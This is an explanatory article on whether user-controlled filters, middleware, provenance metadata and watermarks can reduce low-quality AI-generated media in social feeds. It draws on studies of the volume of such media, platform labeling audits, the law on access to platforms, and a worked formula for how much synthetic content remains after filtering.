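# Can user-controlled filters counter a flood of low-quality synthetic media?

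## What the flood consists of and what a filter has to do

A user-controlled filter is software that lets a user change what they see on a social media platform. It may label posts, hide them, or demote them, which means placing them lower in the feed. Some platforms offer such filters in their own settings. Outside developers supply others, usually called middleware, which sit between a platform and its users and rank, label or filter what those users see. Generative AI models, which produce images, video, audio and text from a short written prompt, let one person fill a great many feeds at very little cost. Both kinds of filter are proposed remedies for this side effect.

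How much a filter can do about the flood depends on what the material is and how much of the feed it makes up.

### Synthetic media and AI slop

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text generated wholly or mostly by an AI model. AI slop is the low-quality subset that people produce in bulk, usually for attention or money. The word "slop" is older than the technology, and Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace its online use to forums such as 4chan in the 2010s, where it was an insult for films and other culture that seemed lazy and alike. Cambridge Dictionary added an AI-related sense in June 2025, but its definition covers very low-quality internet content in general, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence".

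Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, make a similar distinction between slop and synthetic imagery as a whole. Their term "synthetic imagery" covers everything from deepfakes, which put a real person's face or body into fabricated footage, to the pictures that political parties now use in campaigns. Slop is the mass-produced, low-quality portion of this imagery, such as the "Shrimp Jesus" images that spread in 2024 and 2025.

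Much low-quality material is made without AI. For Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, staff at Kapwing, a company that sells video tools, opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short videos. They counted 104 AI-generated videos and 165 examples of "brainrot", the company's term for compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video that is often, but not always, AI-generated. Even if all 104 AI videos were also brainrot, the other 61 brainrot videos were not AI-generated. A perfect AI filter would therefore have left at least 61 brainrot videos among the remaining 396, or about 15%.

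It would also have removed things some viewers want. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* describes "Chloe VS History", a series in which a lifelike AI presenter appears in historical settings. Its maker sees it as a way to bring educational subjects to life, while some viewers complain of historical errors. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the series is slop, but a filter for synthetic media would hide it either way.

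So filtering out AI-generated posts and filtering out low-quality posts require different tools. Whether a model generated a post is a factual question, though sometimes a hard one to answer. Quality depends on taste, so two people who subscribe to the same quality filter may want opposite results from it.

### What people object to

Li and Banks studied how ordinary users understand slop. They collected 516 posts and comments containing "AI slop" from six Reddit communities, including r/youtube, r/instagram and r/FacebookAIslop, dated from January 2023 to October 2025. One author coded the ideas in each post, allowing several codes per post, and grouped the codes into themes. The other checked the result, and the two revised it together.

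Complaints about defects in the content dominated, with 305 instances. The most common were visual errors (108), such as merged bodies, distorted faces, and a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit". The others included moral objections (92), many of them to scenes of animals in distress, nonsensical plots (63), and falsehoods (39). Only 35 instances were about the content being machine-made. In one of these, posters liked the message of an AI-generated picture but still wanted a human artist to redraw it.

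A filter that hid all synthetic media would satisfy the people behind those 35 complaints and remove the distorted faces and the mistreated kittens. But it would use synthetic origin as a proxy for low quality, so it would miss cruelty, nonsense and falsehood made by people. It would also remove material that people enjoy. Li and Banks recorded 68 instances of enjoyment, including one poster who praised a clip of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop". Some creators who put a lot of their own labor into AI-assisted work rejected the label.

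A further 110 instances concerned the platforms. Posters described feeds full of repetition (43), services in decline (41), recommendations they could not refuse (30) and suspiciously high engagement (19). Many had erased years of viewing history or clicked "not interested" hundreds of times, but the same sort of video came back. These posters seem to want the control that a filter is meant to provide. Repetition is harder to filter because it is a fault of the feed as a whole, so software that judges posts one at a time will not detect the fiftieth version of the same cat story as a repeat. Some posters also wrote of "human slop", blaming the people and incentives behind the posts.

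The study cannot show what share of users object to synthetic media, because everyone in the sample was already using a term of abuse for it, on forums that attract people who care about the subject. The counts also reflect one analyst's reading. The sample ends a week after OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator it has since discontinued, so the most common complaint, about visual and narrative defects, may be fading. Li and Banks expect that these defects may not persist as the tools improve. If they fade, origin, morality and volume would presumably account for a larger share of complaints.

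### How much is made

Estimates of volume measure at least three things: how much models generate, how much people upload, and how much reaches viewers. Only the last shows how much a filter has to handle, and it is the hardest to measure.

The amount of synthetic media was small until recently. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reviews studies which estimated that AI-generated images made up less than 0.5% of image posts on Reddit through late 2023, and that AI-generated text made up around 2.5% of a sample of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024.

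Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measured from the feed* that text-to-video services will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion clips in 2026. The lower figure adds up yearly rates derived from six providers' published counts, and about 3.8 billion of it comes from one product, Grok Imagine. The researchers also crawled the public feed of OpenAI's Sora for 54 days and recorded 3.3 million videos, a rate of 22 million a year. A public counter they followed on HeyGen's site implied 111 million a year, including private videos. All of these figures count clips generated, and the fraction that reaches a social platform is unknown.

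Upload figures come mostly from the platforms. TikTok had labeled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, according to Kapwing. The music service Deezer was receiving 75,000 AI tracks a day in April 2026, 44% of its new uploads (*Dream machine*, 2026). For text, the detection company Pangram estimated that 41% of LinkedIn posts showed signs of AI generation, according to *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026).

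The best evidence that the amount of synthetic media published differs from the amount people read comes from the open web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from web crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, ran AI-text detectors over them and corrected statistically for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. They also sorted websites by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. The share was 11.6% among the highest-scoring sites, a few hundred platforms and institutions, and 27.5% among the lowest-scoring, mostly small businesses and personal pages. Someone who follows links from well-known sites will therefore meet less AI text than the overall figure suggests. The estimate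 also includes human text that a model only revised, which is not synthetic media in the strict sense.

### How much is seen

A social feed can do the opposite, since its ranking algorithm may favor whatever holds attention. The early evidence comes from search results. Ruffin, Patel and colleagues, in *Improving Detection and Understanding the Effects of AI-Generated Videos*, crawled TikTok on 24 business days between December 23, 2024 and January 24, 2025, and gathered 3,293 videos. Three researchers split the videos among themselves and marked a video as synthetic if it looked dreamlike or hyper-realistic. They marked 485, or 14.7%.

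This is a useful baseline for hand-coded video, but it is weak evidence about an ordinary feed. The crawl used four political search tags, three of which contained "AI" because the researchers were looking for synthetic videos. Yet the fourth, "Trump And Elon", produced a higher synthetic share (about 17%) than either "AI Generated Election" (12%) or "Kamala Harris AI" (6%), so the word "AI" in a tag was evidently a poor predictor of how many of the results were synthetic.

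In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues ran broader searches in Spain, Germany and Poland, hand-coding the top 30 results for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health and #history. Around a quarter of the TikTok results contained synthetic imagery, but the team found only 13 such posts on Instagram. Accounts that specialize in automated AI content had posted over 80% of the synthetic material in the TikTok results, so a filter that recognized those accounts could have removed most of it without examining the videos. The researchers chose search results because a personalized feed depends on the viewer's behavior, and people who watch synthetic videos get more of them.

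The Kapwing tests did look at feeds, using new accounts with no personal history. On the new YouTube account, 21% of the first 500 videos were AI-generated. On a new TikTok account, in data from May 2026, Kapwing counted 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop. The company also checked 10,742 videos on the pages of popular TikTok tags. The share of slop ranged from 57.4% in Kids and 35% in Science and Education to under 2% in Fitness, Music and Fashion.

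The 59% figure deserves some caution because it comes from a single new TikTok account, and TikTok shows new accounts generic popular material until it has data on what their owners like. Kapwing also defined slop to include any video with obvious AI visuals, whatever its quality, so the figure is closer to a count of recognizable synthetic media. It would have missed videos good enough to pass as real. The 14.7%, 25% and 59% figures don't show a trend, because each comes from a different method. None of these studies sampled the feeds of people who had used a platform for months.

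The synthetic share of what people see seems to vary widely. It may be more than half for a new TikTok user or a small child, and one in a hundred for someone who mostly watches fashion videos.

### Where a filter can sit

A filter can stand in four places between the post and the reader.

- **A platform setting.** The company that runs the feed offers a control. Pinterest, for example, has an option to limit AI-generated content, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, notes in a survey of what the platforms are doing. Snapchat's decision to stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, also in that survey, is a different matter, because it applies to everyone and users have no say.
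- **A third-party labeler.** This is a service that attaches labels to posts or accounts. Its subscribers decide whether their app should hide labeled posts, show a warning or ignore the label. The social network Bluesky supports labelers of this sort.
- **A custom feed.** Someone other than the platform writes an algorithm that selects posts, and users can choose the resulting stream in place of the standard one. Here the filter decides what to include, so an unwanted post simply never appears.
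- **A browser extension.** A small program in the user's web browser alters the page after it loads. It needs no cooperation from the platform, but it has no effect inside a phone app.

The filter needs access to the posts, wherever it runs. A platform has the original file and the history of the account that uploaded it. An extension has whatever the browser has loaded, and an outside labeler or custom feed has whatever the network makes public.

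Next, the filter has to identify which posts are synthetic. It can rely on the uploader's disclosure, on provenance metadata (an attached, signed record of how the file was made), on a watermark (a signal that the generating tool hides in the content), or on a detector (a model that estimates from the content alone whether it is synthetic). Then it has to demote them. A label alone doesn't change a post's position, so some part of the system that controls the display must act on it.

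The other requirements have less to do with software. People have to adopt the filter, and many filters stay off until the user finds them and switches them on. Somebody has to provide the money or volunteer time needed to check every post. The filter also has to keep working once producers who lose views start altering their posts to get past it. A weakness in any of these areas can cancel out strength in another, as when a filter with an excellent detector is never switched on.

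### The arithmetic of filtering

Identification is the step whose effect is easiest to calculate. If half the posts in a feed of 1,000 are synthetic, a filter that catches 90% of synthetic posts and wrongly catches 1% of human ones will hide 450 synthetic posts and 5 human ones. Of the 545 posts that remain, 50 are synthetic, or about 9.2%.

In general, let p be the synthetic share of the feed before filtering. Let d be the catch rate, the share of synthetic posts that the filter identifies, and f the false-positive rate, the share of human-made posts that it wrongly treats as synthetic. The residual share, meaning the part of the feed that is still synthetic afterwards, is

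residual share = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd − (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the synthetic material the filter misses. The denominator is everything left in the feed after the filter removes the synthetic material it catches, pd, and the authentic material it removes by mistake, (1 − p)f.

| Synthetic share before | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Residual share | Human-made share of hidden posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
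| 1.3% (Kapwing's Fashion category) | 90% | 1% | 0.1% | 46% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 1% | 9.2% | 1% |
| 58.8% (Kapwing's new TikTok account) | 90% | 1% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| 50% | one third | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The same filter leaves about eight times as large a synthetic share in a feed that starts at 50% synthetic as in one that starts at 10%. As the flood grows, a filter therefore has to improve just to keep the synthetic share its users see from rising. To bring the 50% feed down to 5%, it would have to catch about 95% of the synthetic items.

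A filter with a low catch rate accomplishes little, even if it has no false alarms. Catching one third lowers the 50% feed only to 40%, which a user might not notice. That rate is realistic for a filter that relies on platforms' labels. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of labeling under EU law, 14 of the 43 deepfakes that experts identified in contexts of systemic risk carried a label.

False positives do the most harm where there is little synthetic media to filter. In the Fashion row, people made nearly half of the hidden posts, even though the filter wrongly hides only one human post in a hundred. This seriously harms those people in order to remove a nuisance their audience had hardly encountered.

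The formula assumes that the filter removes every post it identifies. If the filter only demotes those posts, a person who scrolls far enough will still reach them, and the synthetic share they see will be between the residual share and p. The formula also applies only to people who use the filter. If one user in ten switched on the 90% filter and everyone's feed started at 50% synthetic, the average synthetic share across all users would fall to about 46%.

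## The proposal to let third parties rank and filter feeds

A filter must be able to see the posts in a feed and change which ones appear. On the largest platforms, only the company that runs the feed can fully do both. The middleware proposal would let third parties do this as well.

The proposal predates the flood of synthetic media and grew out of concern about platforms' control over political debate. In 2020 the Stanford Working Group on Platform Scale, led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, argued that a few companies had too much of this control and proposed an "editorial layer" of competing software between the platforms and their users. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) traces similar ideas a little further back. In 2019 the technology writer Mike Masnick had called for replacing closed platforms with open protocols,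 which are shared technical rules that anyone can build on. Others had suggested letting outside organizations curate Facebook's news feed.

### What each version would hand over

Singh (2025), in *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware*, describes four stages in making a feed. The platform starts with an inventory of everything it could show, including posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It then removes or demotes material that breaks its rules. Next, it narrows millions of posts to a few hundred candidates, using data such as the user's location and past activity. Finally, it scores the candidates for some goal, often predicted engagement, and puts them in order. Users have almost no say over the goal, the data or the weights.

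DiResta writes in *Who Decides What You See?* that engagement incentives often amplify divisive or low-quality content. This is the argument for middleware that applies most directly to slop.

Fukuyama's group mainly wanted to take moderation decisions away from the platforms. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Fukuyama describes competing "middleware" companies that would tailor search results and feeds to each user's preferences. A user might ask for products made in America or for a credibility score beside every news source. The startup NewsGuard already sold a browser plugin with such scores for more than 6,000 sources. The platform would keep the posts, accounts and advertising, although Fukuyama thought the government might have to make it share some ad revenue with the middleware companies.

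The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center brought experts together in April 2024 to work out the details. The report by Hogg and colleagues came out of that meeting, and it gives recommendation as much weight as moderation. A user could subscribe to a feed that a newspaper, a sports magazine or a local church puts together. Large platforms would probably still remove illegal, violent and threatening material for everyone.

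Zuckerman and Brickman (2024), in *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, ask for less, treating middleware as a complement to public policy and the platforms' own reforms. Much of their paper is about existing tools, which they want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to regulate. They leave open whom middleware helps or harms.

Singh's proposal goes furthest. It would require platforms to give every middleware company the same access to their application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another, and to stop offering their own recommender algorithms. Singh argues that the middleware layer would otherwise return to the old concentration of power. The ban would also affect people who never change their settings. They would keep the platform's feed, including its slop, under the milder proposals, but Singh's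 would require someone else to rank their feeds. A law would still need to specify who.

### Three designs and their reach

These proposals cover services with very different powers. The posts a service can choose from mostly determine what it can do about synthetic media.

A whole-pool ranker chooses the candidates as well as ordering them. It can draw on everything the platform makes available, so it can replace a synthetic video with a human-made one that the platform would never have shown. It could also deal with the repetition that bothered the Reddit posters in Li and Banks' study, because it could compare all fifty versions of the cat story. The difficulty is the volume of data. Hogg and colleagues give the example of X, where users post perhaps 500 million items a day, or nearly 5,800 a second. The service has to take in and index these items, then produce a ranking in a fraction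 of a second when somebody opens the app.

A simpler variant selects only from a limited set of accounts, or from posts that match a narrow rule. This could suit people who are tired of slop. Keeping a list of a few thousand approved illustrators and musicians (an allowlist) is far easier than judging every post on a platform, although the user would miss good work by people not on the list.

Labelers leave selection to others, so they can remove posts from a feed but cannot add better ones. Their great advantage is that one verdict serves every subscriber, and a verdict on an account covers everything it posts. Labeling a fairly short list of specialized accounts, like those that Stanusch and colleagues found on TikTok, could therefore filter out a lot of synthetic media, at least until the producers opened new accounts. Labelers also depend on other software to act on their labels. NewsGuard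 solved this problem by providing its own browser plugin.

Browser extensions can hide, reorder or add to the posts the platform has already delivered. Academic researchers use them to test alternative feed algorithms without the platform's permission, according to Hogg and colleagues. An extension that only hides or reorders is limited to the posts the platform sends. On a new TikTok account that Kapwing opened, a perfect filter would have left 206 of the first 500 videos. At that rate, a user would have had to load about 1,200 videos to watch 500 without slop.

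### Objections, and whether they apply to slop

Most objections to middleware come from debates about hate speech, harassment and false news. Several are weaker when the target is slop, but it is harder to decide who is responsible for errors.

The privacy objection is that a Facebook user can agree to let a middleware company read their feed, but the friends whose private posts appear in it have not agreed. Hogg and colleagues suggest that the company could send its ranking code to run on the platform's servers and never receive the posts. The platform would then have to provide computing power and databases to its rivals, which they think it is unlikely to do unless it is paid or legally ordered to. Singh also wants a privacy law, with licensing and audits. A slop filter could avoid much of the problem by ignoring friends' private posts. It would miss very little, because people who mass-produce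 videos for attention post them publicly.

Cost and speed are harder to solve. The platforms have argued that only they can sort so much material in time, and Fukuyama replied in 2021 that nobody would know until someone tried. Hogg and colleagues describe a way to share the work that Bluesky already uses, in which a few large services index the whole network and many small feed makers build on top of them. A filter also has far less to do if it checks only the posts delivered to its subscribers. A thousand subscribers who each see 500 posts a day generate at most 500,000 checks, a thousandth of the daily volume on X. But much slop is video, and Hogg and colleagues note that a video platform such as YouTube handles orders of magnitude more data than a platform for text and still images. Running a detector over every clip would presumably cost much more than scanning posts for slurs.

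Middleware may also attract little demand. Fukuyama conceded that NewsGuard seemed to be alone in its market, which might mean that consumers weren't interested. Hogg and colleagues acknowledge that most people rarely change their default settings, but reply that some users want protection badly enough to pay for it, as harassed Twitter users did for Block Party, a tool that blocked and muted accounts in bulk. Newer platforms such as Bluesky may also get people used to having a choice. The argument about willingness to pay doesn't apply as well to low-quality synthetic media. Far more people run into fake cat videos than into harassment campaigns, but the annoyance is mild, and many of them seem unlikely to pay much to avoid it.

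Hogg and colleagues call social fragmentation the most common criticism. People who choose their own rankers may choose ones that flatter their beliefs, and their report describes a hypothetical feed for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Fukuyama replied that the First Amendment protects much false speech anyway, and that the aim was to stop large platforms from amplifying it, not to "cleanse American political discourse of falsehoods". Hogg and colleagues would measure whether a ranker connects people across political divides. They would warn users about rankers that do badly, or even withdraw those rankers' certification.

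Little of this applies to a filter that sorts posts by how they were made. Such a filter could still bias a political feed, because it will hide more posts from a party that campaigns with synthetic images than from rivals that don't.

Middleware is also a poor remedy for harassment, because a filter hides the abuse from its target while everyone else can still see it. Slop is mainly a nuisance to the person looking at it, so hiding it solves most of that person's problem. Deepfakes of real people are an exception, because the person depicted gains very little from filtering their own feed.

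Third-party filters can also make errors. Hogg and colleagues warn that a shared blocklist with vague criteria can include people whom its owner merely dislikes, and they say it is unclear who, if anyone, would supervise middleware companies. Competition would let users leave a service they distrust, and the FTC rules that Zuckerman and Brickman propose, or the certification schemes that Hogg and colleagues discuss, would add some outside control. With slop, however, a serious error usually means that the filter has mistaken an artist's work for synthetic media. The artist is not the customer, and subscribers never see the missing picture, so they have no reason to leave. A fair scheme would have to tell artists how their work was labeled, let them appeal, and find someone to pay for the appeals.

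Singh concedes that a handful of middleware companies might come to dominate in turn, but argues that the antitrust actions against AT&T and Microsoft suggest even a temporary opening can set off a burst of innovation.

### Getting into a closed platform

An outside filter can enter a large platform with permission, usually through an API, or without it, usually through the browser.

Platforms decide who may use their APIs, at what price and for how long. Block Party relied on Twitter's API and had to shut its tool down after the company, now called X, put access behind a paywall. An earlier service, Block Together, let users share their blocklists until Twitter removed the option to export them. A slop filter that depends on a platform's API could be cut off in the same way.

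Extensions avoid that risk because they don't need an API. In the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *A Taxonomy of Middleware*, Isaac Brickman separates client-side access, which only rewrites what the user sees, from server-side access, which sends information to the platform and may ask it to change something. The distinction can matter in court. The German publisher Axel Springer sued the maker of the ad blocker Adblock Plus for unauthorized modification of a computer program. A lower court dismissed the claim, reasoning that blocking an ad changes only the temporary display of a page and that the user had chosen to install the blocker. An extension that hides slop works in much the same way. However, the litigation continued after that ruling, so the ruling offers only limited reassurance.

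In the United States the main threat is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s anti-hacking law that lets companies sue over access to their computers "without authorization". Facebook used it to sue Power Ventures, whose service connected to Facebook without permission. Facebook won only trivial compensation, but nearly a decade of litigation put Power Ventures out of business. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the law, but Hogg and colleagues think it hasn't done so enough to protect middleware. They also point to section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing digital locks on copyrighted material.

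A legal threat is often enough to stop a third-party tool. The British developer Louis Barclay released Unfollow Everything, an extension that let Facebook users empty their news feeds by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages. Facebook, now called Meta, sent him a cease-and-desist letter and banned him for life, and he withdrew the tool in 2021, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Ethan Zuckerman, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on middleware, wanted a court's protection before releasing a successor, Unfollow Everything 2.0. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sued Meta on his behalf on May 1, 2024. As the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* explains, the suit relied on Section 230, a 1996 US law. The law is best known for shielding platforms from liability for what their users post, but it also protects people who provide tools for restricting access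 to unwanted material. The suit asked the court to declare that this protection covered the extension or, failing that, that the extension broke neither Meta's terms of service nor federal and Californian laws on computer access.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley did not decide either point. According to the Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet*, the court believed that Zuckerman needed to write the code first, and the judge left open the possibility that he could return to court later. The formal dismissal followed on November 22, 2024, and the Knight Institute now lists the case as concluded. The maker of a slop filter therefore still doesn't know whether Section 230 would help. A filter would probably be easier to defend than Unfollow Everything 2.0, which would have changed users' accounts on Facebook's servers, because an extension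 that hides posts changes only what appears on the user's own screen.

### What the law requires in 2026

A defense against lawsuits would protect browser extensions, but third-party services that rank the whole pool of available posts need a right to the platform's data. No US or EU rule in force in 2026 appears to require large platforms to give them that access.

Utah has come closest to adopting this proposal. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), whose main duties took effect on July 1, 2026, requires social media companies to provide an interface through which users can share their own data with other services. With a user's permission, third parties can obtain the content that the user has created and be notified when there is more. Companies face fines of up to $2,500 per violation. However, the interface doesn't supply the posts that arrive in a user's feed, which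 a filter would need. The act also exempts "proprietary algorithms, ranking systems" and other internal mechanisms. A service could in theory collect posts from Utah residents who had each given permission and build a feed from them outside the platform. That feed would be small, but it might contain little slop because slop producers would have little reason to sign up.

In March 2026 one legislator proposed a version of the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) that would have repealed the act. The legislature amended the act instead. From July 2027 companies must share data continuously and in real time, and they must get a user's consent before including that user's data in someone else's transfer. The exemption for ranking systems remains.

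Two American bills would have gone further. The federal ACCESS Act would have let users of large platforms hand their moderation settings to a third party, and a New York bill explicitly covered feeds and recommendations. Hogg and colleagues thought both were dormant at the end of 2024.

Any such law would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted moderation, a majority of the Supreme Court indicated that platforms have a right to apply their own editorial policies to their main feeds. Hogg and colleagues argue that a middleware mandate would interfere less than those laws did, because a platform could keep its own policies and would only have to offer others alongside them. They admit that a court might still see the mandate as compelled speech. The reach of *Moody* is still unsettled, and Masnick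 reported on the website Techdirt in June 2026 that the Florida case was going to trial.

The EU's Digital Markets Act gives users of the largest platforms, and third parties they authorize, a right to transfer data "continuously and in real time". That could help middleware companies, but it does not require platforms to show their feeds in an order someone else chose. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but the platform still ranks that feed.

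Article 7 of the DMA requires large messaging services to work with smaller ones, and the European Commission had until May 3, 2026 to assess whether to extend it to social networks. The Commission's *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* reported "no clear demand" for interoperability between the designated networks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* that the Commission was using complexity as an excuse, since the DMA already requires messaging services to interoperate despite the technical difficulties.

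The dispute has limited relevance to a slop filter, because extending Article 7 would let people on different networks communicate without changing how each network ranks posts. A proposal from the policy group FOTI is closer to what a filter needs. It would extend Article 6(7), which gives outside developers access to features of phone operating systems and virtual assistants, so that they could also add functions to existing social networks. The Commission would have to carry out a market investigation and then adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

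## Labels attached at the source: disclosure, metadata and watermarks

A filter with access to a feed still has to identify which posts are synthetic. The easiest way is to read a label that somebody attached when they made or uploaded the file. The label may be a declaration by the uploader, a signed record inside the file, or a watermark in the picture or sound. Because the filter doesn't have to classify the content itself, it needs little computing power and should rarely mistake a photograph for a synthetic image. But it will miss every synthetic post that arrives without a readable label, and labels go missing at several points before a post reaches the filter.

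### The uploader's declaration

The simplest label relies on the uploader ticking a box. The platform stores the answer with the post, shows viewers a label, and can use the answer when ranking posts. TikTok requires users to label realistic AI-generated content and may remove clips they leave unlabeled (Thubron, *TikTok is adding a slider to avoid AI junk*).

The declaration is attached to the post rather than the video, so when someone downloads a clip and uploads it again, the new post has no declaration unless that person adds one. TikTok acknowledges that labels can disappear when people re-upload or edit clips elsewhere.

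Declarations also depend on uploaders' honesty. An account that relies on views has little reason to declare a video if doing so will get it hidden, unless the platform has another way to detect undeclared videos. TikTok's rule also covers only realistic material, so an obviously impossible picture such as Shrimp Jesus may not need a declaration, even though many users would like to filter out such images.

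### Provenance metadata

With provenance metadata, the tool that generates the content labels it, so the uploader doesn't have to. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records are called Content Credentials. For an AI-generated image, the process works roughly as follows.

1. The generator writes a set of statements about the image. They name the tool and give a "digital source type", which marks the image as the output of a trained model.
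2. It computes a hash of the image data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and adds this to the statements.
3. The company that runs the generator signs the statements with its private cryptographic key and attaches a certificate that identifies it. The user signs nothing.
4. The generator stores the whole package, called a manifest, in the image file.
5. When someone uploads the file, the platform's software looks for a manifest, checks the signature and certificate, and recomputes the hash. If everything matches and the source type indicates AI, the platform can label the post.

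A valid signature on a manifest shows who made its statements and that the image hasn't changed since. It can't show that the statements are true, though a generator company has no obvious reason to describe its own output falsely. A missing manifest doesn't show whether an image is synthetic, because most ordinary photographs don't have one either.

Manifests are easy to lose by accident. A screenshot is a new file, so it contains the picture without the manifest. Many apps discard the metadata when they recompress images. An editing program that doesn't support C2PA may drop the manifest or leave one whose hash no longer matches the picture.

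A platform may fail to read an image's source record even when the record is intact. In *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, compares the metadata that three generators write with the metadata that platforms read. OpenAI and Google both put the source type in a C2PA manifest, but they follow different versions of the specification. Meta AI puts the same term in ordinary photo metadata, which has no signature. LinkedIn checks C2PA and ignores the ordinary field, while Instagram seems to do the reverse. Pinterest checks both but can't interpret Google's more complex manifests. So an image from Google's Gemini with an intact manifest could get a label on LinkedIn but not on Pinterest or Instagram. IPTC recommends that every generator write the information in both places.

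### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. The generator changes pixel values or sound samples by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern spread across the image or recording. Software designed for that watermark later estimates whether the pattern is present. Companies use different patterns, so software that reads one company's watermark usually can't detect another's.

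OpenAI adopted Google's watermark, SynthID, in 2026, according to a guide to detection tools from the broadcasters' association EBU (2026). Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal. TikTok announced in late 2025 that it would add a watermark to videos made with its own tools and to uploads with C2PA metadata. Watermarking those uploads matters more for a filter, since it gives TikTok a way to recognize a video that is uploaded again after losing its metadata.

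Small tests suggest that watermarks survive light editing but not heavier changes. *Briefing* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that Gemini recognized all ten slightly edited screenshots of Google AI images that Mantzarlis gave it, but failed on an image that a student had cropped heavily and distorted at random. EBU saw SynthID fail on a photograph of a screen. The ten screenshots are a small sample, but they suggest that SynthID is more robust than *AB 2713* (2026) implies. That analysis, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warns that common screenshot tools can strip watermarks relatively easily.

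*Meta's AI detector can't catch its own cropped fakes*, from The Next Web, describes a Reuters test in which Meta's watermark did worse. Reuters generated 40 images with Meta's image model, and Meta's public detector recognized every original. After Reuters cropped them to about a third or a half of their size, the detector missed 55%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Crops of this size are routine on social media. Turning a widescreen picture into a vertical one for a phone, for example, leaves about 32% of it. In University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026), detection researcher Siwei Lyu, who had not evaluated Meta's tool, said that resizing, heavy compression and editing can also weaken a watermark, depending on its design.

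Watermarks can produce false positives too. The California committee describes how someone could run a real photograph through a generator and get it back unchanged except for a watermark. A more common case is probably a photographer using an AI tool to remove a lamppost from a real photograph. A filter that hides everything with a watermark would treat that photograph as synthetic media unless the watermark distinguishes altered images from created ones.

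### Two audits of the platforms' labels

The best evidence on how often these signals lead to a visible label comes from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. In the autumn of 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labeled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labeled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators.

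For a second audit, published in March 2026, Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI to create more than 200 images and videos, then posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn, and Google was adding C2PA metadata more consistently. Whether a post was labeled depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used for the upload.

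IPTC's account of the formats explains much of this. LinkedIn recognized all the files from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta, while Pinterest recognized OpenAI's and Meta's files but missed Google's. If each generator supplied about a third of the files, recognizing two of the three would produce a labeling rate of 67%. A platform that combined LinkedIn's reader with Pinterest's might therefore have labeled nearly all of them, so the remaining gap for these two platforms, the best performers, looks like a modest software task. Instagram's result is harder to excuse because, if a third of its 105 images came from Meta AI, it failed to label more than half of the images from its own parent company's generator.

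Neither audit shows what share of the synthetic posts in a real feed gets a label. In the spring audit, a person uploaded test files from three companies that had promised to mark their output. Slop producers use many other tools. For example, the audit included no files from Grok Imagine, which accounts for more than half of the AI video clips in the lower estimate by Coignion and colleagues. Producers also edit clips together, add captions, and repost material from other platforms, and each step can remove a signal. People who run an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

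The audits also couldn't measure the false-positive rate, because all the test files were synthetic. A platform may have detected the signal even if it showed no label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who works on the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Such a platform could demote a synthetic post without labeling it, so its filter might perform better than the audits suggest.

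### The ceiling on a filter that relies on labels

Applying the residual share formula to these results gives an upper limit for a filter that hides everything the platform visibly labels. The table assumes no false positives.

| Platform | Test files labeled, spring 2026 | Residual share if 10% of the feed is synthetic | Residual share if 50% is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 3.5% | 25% |
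| YouTube | about 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 6.9% | 40% |
| Instagram | 14% | 8.7% | 46% |

At these catch rates, a label-based filter would have cut the synthetic share of Kapwing's new YouTube feed from 21% to about 12%, and of its new TikTok feed from 59% to about 49%. The YouTube user would probably notice the change, but nearly half the videos in the TikTok feed would still be synthetic.

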